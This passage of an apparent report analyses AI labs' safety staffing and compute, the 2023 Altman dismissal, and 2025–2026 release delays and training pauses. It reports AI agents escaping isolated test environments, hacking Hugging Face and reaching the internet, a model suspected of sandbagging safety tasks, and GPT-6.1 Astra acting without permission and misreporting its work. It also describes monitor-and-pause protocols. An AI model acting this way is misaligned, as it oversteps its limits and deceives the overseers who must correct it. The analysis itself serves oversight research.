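Other companies have made similar changes. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles, but it kept a separate office that set the rules. That November, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to its generative AI products. Google DeepMind has scaled back some of its interpretability work, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. DeepMind's researchers described this as a move towards more practical methods,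 so it's weak evidence that the company cares less about safety.

### How much computing power goes to safety now?

The best recent figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate leaves out the computing power that serves customers, so safety's share of Anthropic's total computing power is lower. It also covers only one week and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures, which it expects to change if developers agree to slow down together.

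Safety's small share of Anthropic's computing budget is still a lot of money. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (You). Most of its computing power goes to research and development, so if that July week was typical, safety used between $300 million and $600 million of the quarter's spending. By comparison, Anthropic spent $433 million on all its computing in 2023.

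OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing overhead, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If that applies to all the work being monitored, a job that used 100 units of computing power would now use 120, and monitoring would take a sixth of the total. This is a substantial amount, but it goes to watching models at work. Researchers can't use it for alignment experiments, so it doesn't replace the computing budget that Superalignment was promised.

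Figures for staff are scarcer. Superalignment's 25 people would have made up about 3% of the roughly 770 that OpenAI employed in late 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that departures had cut the number to about 16. That is one former employee's count, and none of the large developers appears to publish a regular count of its safety staff. A total would be hard to interpret because a company could raise it by relabelling engineers. Job titles also don't guarantee resources. Transformer reports that some employees at AI companies say they have little more access to advanced models than academics do.

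Safety researchers outside the companies have much less money than those inside. Coefficient Giving, one of the field's main funders, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI, according to Transformer. Anthropic may have spent more than that on computing for safety in a single quarter. OpenAI has given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute created to fund independent research. OpenAI says independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. So a researcher who leaves a developer because its safety budget is too small will usually have a smaller budget outside the companies.

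### Who would give up the chips?

A developer with a fixed supply of chips can give more to safety research only by taking them from customers or from the researchers who make models more capable. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model of this choice. Taking chips from customers reduces their service now but does not delay new models. Taking them from capability research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better products. If those products are worth a lot, the chips should come from customers. If they are worth less, the chips should come from both customers and capability research.

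In Gan's main simulation, moving chips from customers to safety work early on cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the initial danger was lower. Rules that also slowed capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about how much a given amount of computing power improves safety, which nobody has measured, so a company can't use them to decide what percentage of its computing power should go to safety.

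Gan's model is relevant to promises like OpenAI's. Among the fixed-share rules he tested, committing to a share for safety before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless safety research also makes models more capable. Uncertainty about the research is therefore a weak reason to refuse such a commitment. Executives have a stronger practical reason, because customers already want more of Anthropic's computing power than it can supply, and the head of sales can say exactly how much revenue each chip moved to safety would have earned.

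### How long do testers get?

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, the Washington Post reported that July. Some employees said they felt pressed to finish in time for a launch date the company had already chosen, and that OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

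In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test new models, when they used to have months. Some testers of its o3 model had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and Heidecke said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

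OpenAI's reply is partly right. Automated tests can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 could cover more than a week in 2023. They help less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The break-in at the simulated hospital emerged only because someone let the model run longer than usual, and a researcher who finds something strange on the sixth day of a seven-day test has little time to investigate it.

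Testers also do not always get to finish before a model reaches the public. Campbell testified that Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it.

Neither OpenAI's safety framework nor Anthropic's appears to set a minimum number of days for testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, the company was producing reinforcement learning tasks faster than it could check them. Models practise on these tasks during training, and a badly designed one can teach a model to cheat. People had to judge each task that the automated checks flagged, and they wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. In April the company stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month while staff checked them and rebuilt the system. They found problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

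Anthropic ran short of reviewers despite having more money than almost any company its age. A month without new work gave the reviewers time to find faults that had got through review. The company suspects the remaining faults contributed to later incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems.

### Why measurable work wins

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom offered an explanation for this kind of shortage in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When tasks compete for an employee's time and some are much easier to measure than others, a larger reward for a measurable task draws effort away from the rest. In the simplest case, the employee has two tasks and finds an hour of either equally tiring, so she will divide her time only if an extra hour pays the same on both. An employer who can't measure one task can't pay for it, so any bonus for the other will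 attract all her effort.

Suppose a product manager at an AI company divides her team's five-day week between new features and safety testing. Features bring in revenue, and her bonus is 0.1% of that revenue. Testing lowers the yearly chance of an accident that would cost the company $10 billion.

| Days on features | Days on testing | Yearly revenue | Chance of accident | Expected loss avoided | Total benefit | Her bonus |
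|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $150 million | 2% | $0 | $150 million | $150,000 |
| 4 | 1 | $140 million | 1.4% | $60 million | $200 million | $140,000 |
| 3 | 2 | $120 million | 1% | $100 million | $220 million | $120,000 |
| 2 | 3 | $90 million | 0.75% | $125 million | $215 million | $90,000 |

The manager earns the most if she does no testing, even though two days of testing would be best for the company. If she skips it, the company loses $70 million a year in expected benefit, but its accounts will show only that revenue is $30 million higher.

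If the company paid her a bonus for every year without an accident, the bonus would have to exceed $5 million to make the second day of testing worthwhile for her. That day costs her $20,000 in revenue bonus and lowers the chance of an accident by only 0.4 percentage points ($20,000 divided by 0.004 is $5 million). She would also have a 98% chance of collecting the safety bonus without doing any testing, so a year without an accident would be almost no evidence that she had been careful.

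Holmström and Milgrom argue that companies should sometimes pay no bonus, even for work that is easy to measure. On a fixed salary, the manager loses no pay by testing for two days a week as the company asks. They also suggest separating the jobs, so that some employees do the measurable work for large bonuses while others do the rest for a fixed salary. This is an argument for separate safety teams, and against moving safety staff into groups that the company judges by their product launches.

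A separate team still needs someone to fund it, and the executive who allocates the chips faces the same problem as the manager, on a larger scale. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter, but Leike's Superalignment team was working on systems that did not yet exist. It had mostly papers to show the executives, while a product team could show what it had earned since the last review.

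The theory also fits the timing of OpenAI's monitoring costs, which the company announced weeks after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Spending on safety becomes easier to defend after an accident, because a loss that was previously only a probability now has a known cost.

But the theory doesn't show that bonuses caused any of these shortages. Many safety researchers took their jobs because AI worries them and would do the work without a bonus. Executives may also refuse a request because they think the research won't succeed. And some safety work earns money, since businesses want models that follow instructions and don't leak their data. The theory predicts neglect only where the benefits are hard to see, which is largely true of research on controlling future systems.

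### Safety work outside the safety teams

The companies can reply that counting only safety teams misses most of their safety work, because engineers throughout the business do it. OpenAI responded in this way to the report about its Preparedness team. The argument has some merit, because the people who design a training task are often best placed to fix it. Anthropic made its task designers do so in April.

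Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that month, six times as many people as Superalignment had at the end. Its security team led a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work.

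This is good evidence that a developer can put protection ahead of products when its leaders want to, without waiting for a public accident. Anthropic says it acted because its Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and because its own use of AI agents was growing faster than its controls. The company later paused some training as well.

However, the transfer was temporary, and most teams had met their exit criteria by early summer. Much of the work also protected things any company would want to protect, such as customers' data and the models themselves. Managers could check whether a team had closed an old account or blocked a network connection, so Holmström and Milgrom would expect a company to fund this kind of safety work. Exit criteria are harder to write for research into why a model behaves recklessly.

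At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests in an outside company's environment. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. It says the spring's work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

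## What did the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 show?

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and by the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back. The board had a clear legal right to dismiss him, but almost everyone with informal power at OpenAI wanted him to stay. Some of the best evidence about those five days is sworn testimony from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against the company in 2024.

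### Four votes out of six

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year, and nobody had replaced them by November. The six remaining members were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

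Four directors are a majority on a board of six but not on a board of nine. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (October 2025), Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year but was waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

Altman's opponents could easily have lost their majority on the board. In October 2023 Toner published an article that praised Anthropic and criticised OpenAI, and Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board. Sutskever says he supported her leaving at one point. If an ally of Altman's had taken her seat, the board would have split three against three.

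The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of sethis executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". On 16 November the four directors signed the decision to dismiss Altman, according to The Verge Today's *Mira murati sam altman musk trial ouster* (2026).

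### From Friday to Tuesday

The board announced its decision the next day, a Friday. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), it said Altman "was not consistently candid" with the directors, but it gave no examples. The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned as president within hours. Three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, left too. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, testified that nobody had warned him, although his company was OpenAI's largest investor.

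Over the weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever testified that he didn't know which side had suggested it. He recalled that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call, where they sounded excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended soon afterwards. He was very unhappy about the proposal, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive".

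OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would collapse without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. She had a legal point, because the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and had no duty to preserve its subsidiary in all circumstances. But it was a serious mistake to say this to people whose jobs depended on that subsidiary, and the employees' letter repeated her remark as a grievance.

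On Sunday the negotiations over Altman's return broke down. Murati had been working to bring him back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter telling the board they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

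Shear then threatened to resign as well unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman and Brockman returned, Altman as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats. D'Angelo kept his, joined by two new directors: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

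No shareholder or court overruled the directors during those five days. Altman could return only if they agreed. In exchange, he accepted an outside investigation, and neither he nor Brockman immediately rejoined the board. The directors' formal power therefore helped them negotiate the terms of his return, but in practice it did not let them choose who ran the company.

### Was the dismissal about safety?

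The directors who dismissed Altman testified mostly about his honesty, though many people assumed at the time that they had dismissed him over a dangerous model. One of them, Toner, said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

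One example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner claimed that the board learned about it on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the company had gone ahead without telling it (The Standard, *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*).

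One complaint in Sutskever's memo was closer to safety. He accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed models before their release. Even this complaint was about Altman's honesty, and Sutskever didn't know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review.

Honesty and safety overlap, because directors who can't trust the chief executive's account of a model can't judge whether it is safe to release. McCauley testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. She also worried about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. OpenAI's directors believed their chief executive would not reliably have told them about the hospital test in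 the two-week case.

Altman denies this. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he testified that there had been misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board".

Some of the board's evidence was also weak. Sutskever admitted under questioning that he had relied on Murati for several of his claims and had not checked them with the others involved. For example, he repeated a story that Altman had been pushed out of his previous job at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, for similar behaviour. Murati had heard it from a colleague, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He now says the episode taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

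However, Murati later confirmed some of the substance under oath, testifying that Altman had sometimes deceived her and others, had undermined her and had told different people opposite things.

The lawsuit did not settle who was right, because the court never had to decide whether Altman had misled his board. Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. He wanted $150 billion for its charitable arm, an end to its for-profit structure, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that these included his claim against Microsoft. Musk promised to appeal, according to International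 Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

### WilmerHale's review

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the old board had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately.

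WilmerHale criticised how the directors dismissed Altman. They had acted quickly, without warning important partners and without making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

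That last phrase leaves open whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that doesn't require dismissal. The finding about the public statement means the directors gave their real reasons, but it doesn't confirm that Altman had been dishonest.

OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, so outsiders can't check the summary against it. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that Altman had to leave would have undone that deal. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence but was too far removed to assess the investigation. Altman rejoined the board after the review. Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation,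 and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

### Did employees sign for the money?

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their shares (strictly, rights to a portion of the profits) to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

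Suppose an engineer's shares were worth $3 million at the new valuation. If Altman stayed away, OpenAI might be equally likely to collapse, making her shares worthless, or to fall back to a valuation of about $29 billion, making them worth $1 million. Her shares would then be worth $500,000 on average, so Altman's return would be worth $2.5 million to her.

This explains why she would want the letter to succeed, but it explains less well why she would sign it, since one more name among 700 changes very little. If her signature raised the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $2,500 to her. She might care more about what her colleagues would think if her name was missing. In December 2023, Business Insider reported that some employees had felt pressure to sign and that few wanted to work for Microsoft.

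Comparing the employees who signed with those who didn't would help to test the financial explanation. If employees with few shares signed as often as those with many, money probably wasn't the main reason. No such comparison is public, but even if half the staff had large holdings and all of them signed, the totals imply that about 82% of the other half signed too. Either shares mattered to nearly everyone, including people with small holdings, or many employees had other reasons.

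Sutskever's vote also counts against a purely financial explanation. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion in May 2026, when the company was valued at $852 billion. When he voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, his stake was worth about $700 million at the price in the planned sale, if he owned the same fraction of the company then. He testified that he hadn't been worried that weekend about losing his shares. He said he later supported Altman's return to stop the company from being destroyed.

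### Loyalty to Altman

The best evidence for loyalty is the resignations on the Friday. Brockman and the three researchers left before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and before there was a letter to sign, so they were taking a risk. Sutskever's surprise also fits this explanation. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", which suggests that he misjudged how much many of them liked Altman.

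But people could want Altman back without trusting him. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against him, yet she wanted him to remain chief executive because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Jan Leike, the Superalignment leader who later resigned over safety, said publicly that the board should go. Signatures from people like these probably reflect fear for the company more than devotion to Altman.

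If employees would have accepted another chief executive whom they respected and the board supported, their loyalty to Altman would seem less important. The directors never found out whether employees would do so, because the first replacement wanted Altman back and the second wouldn't stay without an explanation for his dismissal.

### The board's silence

The directors lost the people they most needed because they failed to explain themselves. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification. Nadella couldn't get clear answers either, and he told the court that the handling of the dismissal was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The directors also told employees almost nothing, even as McCauley and others on the board heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them "there's been an evil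 coup".

The directors may have had understandable reasons for saying so little. Publishing the screenshots would have exposed Murati as a source while she was running the company. They were also under legal pressure. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports Toner's complaint that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her.

The directors might have failed even if they had explained the dismissal more fully. Altman could have replied that much of the memo was second-hand and that the directors had not asked him about any of it. He was still chief executive when the accusations came out under oath in 2026, which suggests that the accusations alone were not enough to turn the company against him. This is imperfect evidence about 2023, because by 2026 OpenAI had a different board and most of its employees had joined after the dismissal.

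Of the four explanations, the directors could most easily have addressed this one. They could have investigated for a few weeks, prepared a statement with examples, spoken to Microsoft and found a replacement who knew the reasons and supported the decision. The risk was that Altman would find out and remove a director first.

### Microsoft's computing power

Microsoft was OpenAI's main source of computing power and had broad rights to its technology, so with its offer to hire OpenAI's employees, most of the company could plausibly have re-formed at Microsoft within weeks. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised to match the employees' pay.

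Nadella's testimony partly supports this explanation. He said that Microsoft would have kept its position in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed: "It all just doesn't disappear." He wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly so that they wouldn't found a competitor or join Google or Musk's xAI. The court also saw texts in which he and Altman discussed who should join the new board, so Microsoft's views clearly counted even though it had no vote.

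However, there is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power if Altman stayed away. Such a message would greatly strengthen this explanation. Nadella said publicly during the crisis that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with OpenAI. The resignations and the campaign to bring Altman back also began before Microsoft offered anyone a job, which counts against Microsoft as the original cause.

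Employees probably turned against the board because they feared for the company and nobody had given them a good reason to accept that risk. The share sale gave them more to lose, and Microsoft's offer to hire them meant the directors had to take their threat to leave seriously. The board might have held out for longer without that offer, and some employees might have reconsidered. Fewer employees would probably have signed the letter if there had been no share sale, but the board couldn't have run OpenAI for long even if only half the staff had left.

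### What other boards can learn from it

Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that companies' self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. Their own case offers only limited support for this general claim. Someone who initially considered every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely for dismissals like this one should, after one failure, estimate the rate at about 67%. There would still be a 95% chance that the true rate was between 16% and 99%.

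Even that calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the case as a random draw. This dismissal is famous because it failed so badly. Boards that replace a chief executive without a revolt attract much less attention, and their directors' conversations don't come out in lawsuits.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had undisputed authority to dismiss Sam Altman, but it could not make his dismissal last a week. This one case disproves the claim that a nonprofit board with such authority can always stop an AI company from going wrong by dismissing the person in charge.

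The case is a better guide to companies that closely resemble OpenAI as it was in 2023. OpenAI had about 770 employees then, few enough for one partner to offer to hire nearly all of them. It now has several thousand, which would make such an offer harder to repeat. The independence that was supposed to make the old board strong also left it without allies, because investors hadn't elected its directors and had no reason to defend them. A board is in a much better position to dismiss a chief executive if the main shareholders support it, but those shareholders may care less about safety.

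Altman's dismissal is also weaker evidence about other formal powers, such as the power to delay a release. Dismissing him threatened the whole company at once. A board that delayed one release by two months would leave the chief executive in charge and the employees' shares worth roughly what they were before, so it would have less reason to fear a mass resignation. That could change if the chief executive threatened to resign over the delay, because the directors would then have to decide whether they could run the company without him, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

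## When have safety objections changed a decision?

AI companies have delayed models several times, which is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. They have also released models that their own staff had doubts about. In the best-known early cases, Microsoft bypassed the safety reviewers in 2022 and OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts in 2025. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training, and OpenAI cancelled a release that was only weeks away. The companies have said very little about who persuaded them, although they have said a good deal about what they stopped.

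### The Bing test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. A joint Deployment Safety Board, with members from Microsoft and OpenAI, was supposed to review such releases first, but it had not approved this one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4, then confirmed it and said the board had later approved the tests.

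Microsoft went ahead without waiting for the safety board's review, so nobody had to overrule the board. OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 book about Altman, reports that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the test. Waiting for the review would probably have delayed a small trial only briefly, and there is no sign that anyone suffered for skipping it. The episode did more damage to the directors' trust in Altman, which mattered a year later.

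The researcher in the two-week case could lose in the same way. If the company's partner calls its launch a limited test, the model may reach the public before anyone asks for her opinion.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them, even when they were angry, impulsive or deluded.

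OpenAI published an unusually candid account a week later. The update had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who tried it by hand said it felt slightly off. They had not identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's pre-release tests did not check for it. The company decided to release the update because of the positive test and trial results, despite the testers' concerns. It later called this "the wrong call", but did not say who made it.

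A delay would have done OpenAI little harm, since the update only changed an existing product. OpenAI overruled the testers because their evidence was hard to measure, as Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict. If one of them had measured the flattery, OpenAI might have decided differently.

Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It also promised to formally treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. But someone other than the testers would still decide whether their doubts were serious enough.

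### OpenAI's pauses in July and August 2026

OpenAI paused access to one model before the public knew of any danger. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes the model, which was trained to work on hard problems for long periods. The pause came after a limited group inside the company tried the model and saw kinds of failure that the usual tests had missed. OpenAI used those failures to write new tests.

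The next day it announced that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, according to AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). They had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out how the company responded:

- **Immediately:** it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. It then let this work restart piece by piece under new controls.
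- **For two weeks:** it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.
- **From 7 August:** it applied stricter rules to Astra, which might have reached the Critical threshold.
- **Until 28 August:** it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on products continued during the pause. OpenAI also told the White House that it would delay Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

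OpenAI has not said who asked for these pauses or who approved them. Mia Glaese publicly supported them, saying in August that "we are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. But she runs research as well as safety, so her statement doesn't show whether the safety teams had to persuade anyone.

The cost is also unclear. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that investigating the hack had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The delay may have cost much more, but OpenAI could have used some of the chips for other work, and outsiders don't know when it would otherwise have released Astra.

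The episode gave safety staff some new power. When a monitor now flags that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the safety, security and research teams all receive an alert. If they can't rule out a real violation within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The researcher in the two-week case has no comparable power, although OpenAI's rule covers only work inside the company, not releases. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment research to its new, more secure systems ahead of other work.

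After the pauses, OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and soon afterwards to paying ChatGPT customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most powerful cyber features to a small group of testers.

OpenAI had new evidence to support this decision. It gave models very hard or impossible tasks and left them an opportunity to attack the systems around them instead. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests that simulated the Hugging Face evaluation, and Astra never did. But in its own simulations, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

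Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was also still concerned. He said he was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety-related tasks it disliked, according to Transformer. OpenAI acknowledged that it probably couldn't catch the model doing this covertly. Williams spoke publicly around the time of the release, and it isn't clear whether he had asked for a delay.

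### The September pause

OpenAI paused training of its top AI models after an agent in a training run got around its restrictions and reached the internet on 20 September. The run's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that the incident exposed a gap in its network controls.

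The monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint. But the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. If this was the most serious kind of alert, the August rule allowed half an hour. Staff had the authority to stop the run, but that authority is less useful in an emergency if they aren't sure when they should use it.

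OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system for others. It also gave up training the model involved, even though its reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. OpenAI did not say how much abandoning the model cost. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made since July had proved insufficient. There is no public record of anyone at OpenAI arguing in August that those upgrades weren't ready.

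The timing makes it hard to tell why OpenAI paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company made the decision hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI had stopped the affected run five days earlier, before outsiders knew about it. Stopping that run was plainly a response to the technical failure. The wider pause could have been a response to the failure, the bad publicity or both. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

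### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The safety team had found that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

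According to Mint's summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a hard task. A more persistent model is more useful but has more opportunities to do something nobody authorised. OpenAI had to choose between usefulness and caution, and this time it chose caution.

This is the closest real example to the two-week case. A safety team reported a problem shortly before a planned release, and the company cancelled the release, although the model is not known to have harmed anyone outside the company. It may also show that earlier defeats can be useful. In 2025 OpenAI promised to let deception and unreliability block a launch, and 17 months later it held back a model partly because the model's reports about its own actions were inaccurate. OpenAI has not confirmed that the promise played any part.

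It is less clear how much power the safety team had. Altman or his delegate makes release decisions, and OpenAI has not said whether he needed persuading. The problems were also bad for business, so a head of sales might have agreed with Jain. Customers who give an AI agent access to their accounts don't want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did.

OpenAI was also in a good position to wait. It had released GPT-6 Astra that month, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the previous week. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that further models were due soon. *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that pauses in training won't mean very much if OpenAI can do most of the training for a model like GPT-6.1 within a week. On that view, cancelling one version may delay its improvements only until the next version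 is ready. The safety team's objection would still have mattered if the next version was safer, but it would have hurt OpenAI much less than a long halt.

### Anthropic's pauses

In its August post on alignment and security, a month after disclosing its models' break-ins, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It did not name anyone who had asked for these steps or say how much they cost. In February, the company had dropped its pledge to pause, so the steps were voluntary, and safety staff could not have pointed to a rule against continuing.

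The month-long freeze in April on changes to training tasks is better evidence of caution, because it came before those break-ins were public. Anthropic says no safety incident caused its six-week delay to the first stage of training its new models. If safety staff won that delay by argument alone, it would be one of their clearest successes, but the company may have had another reason.

### California's lawsuit

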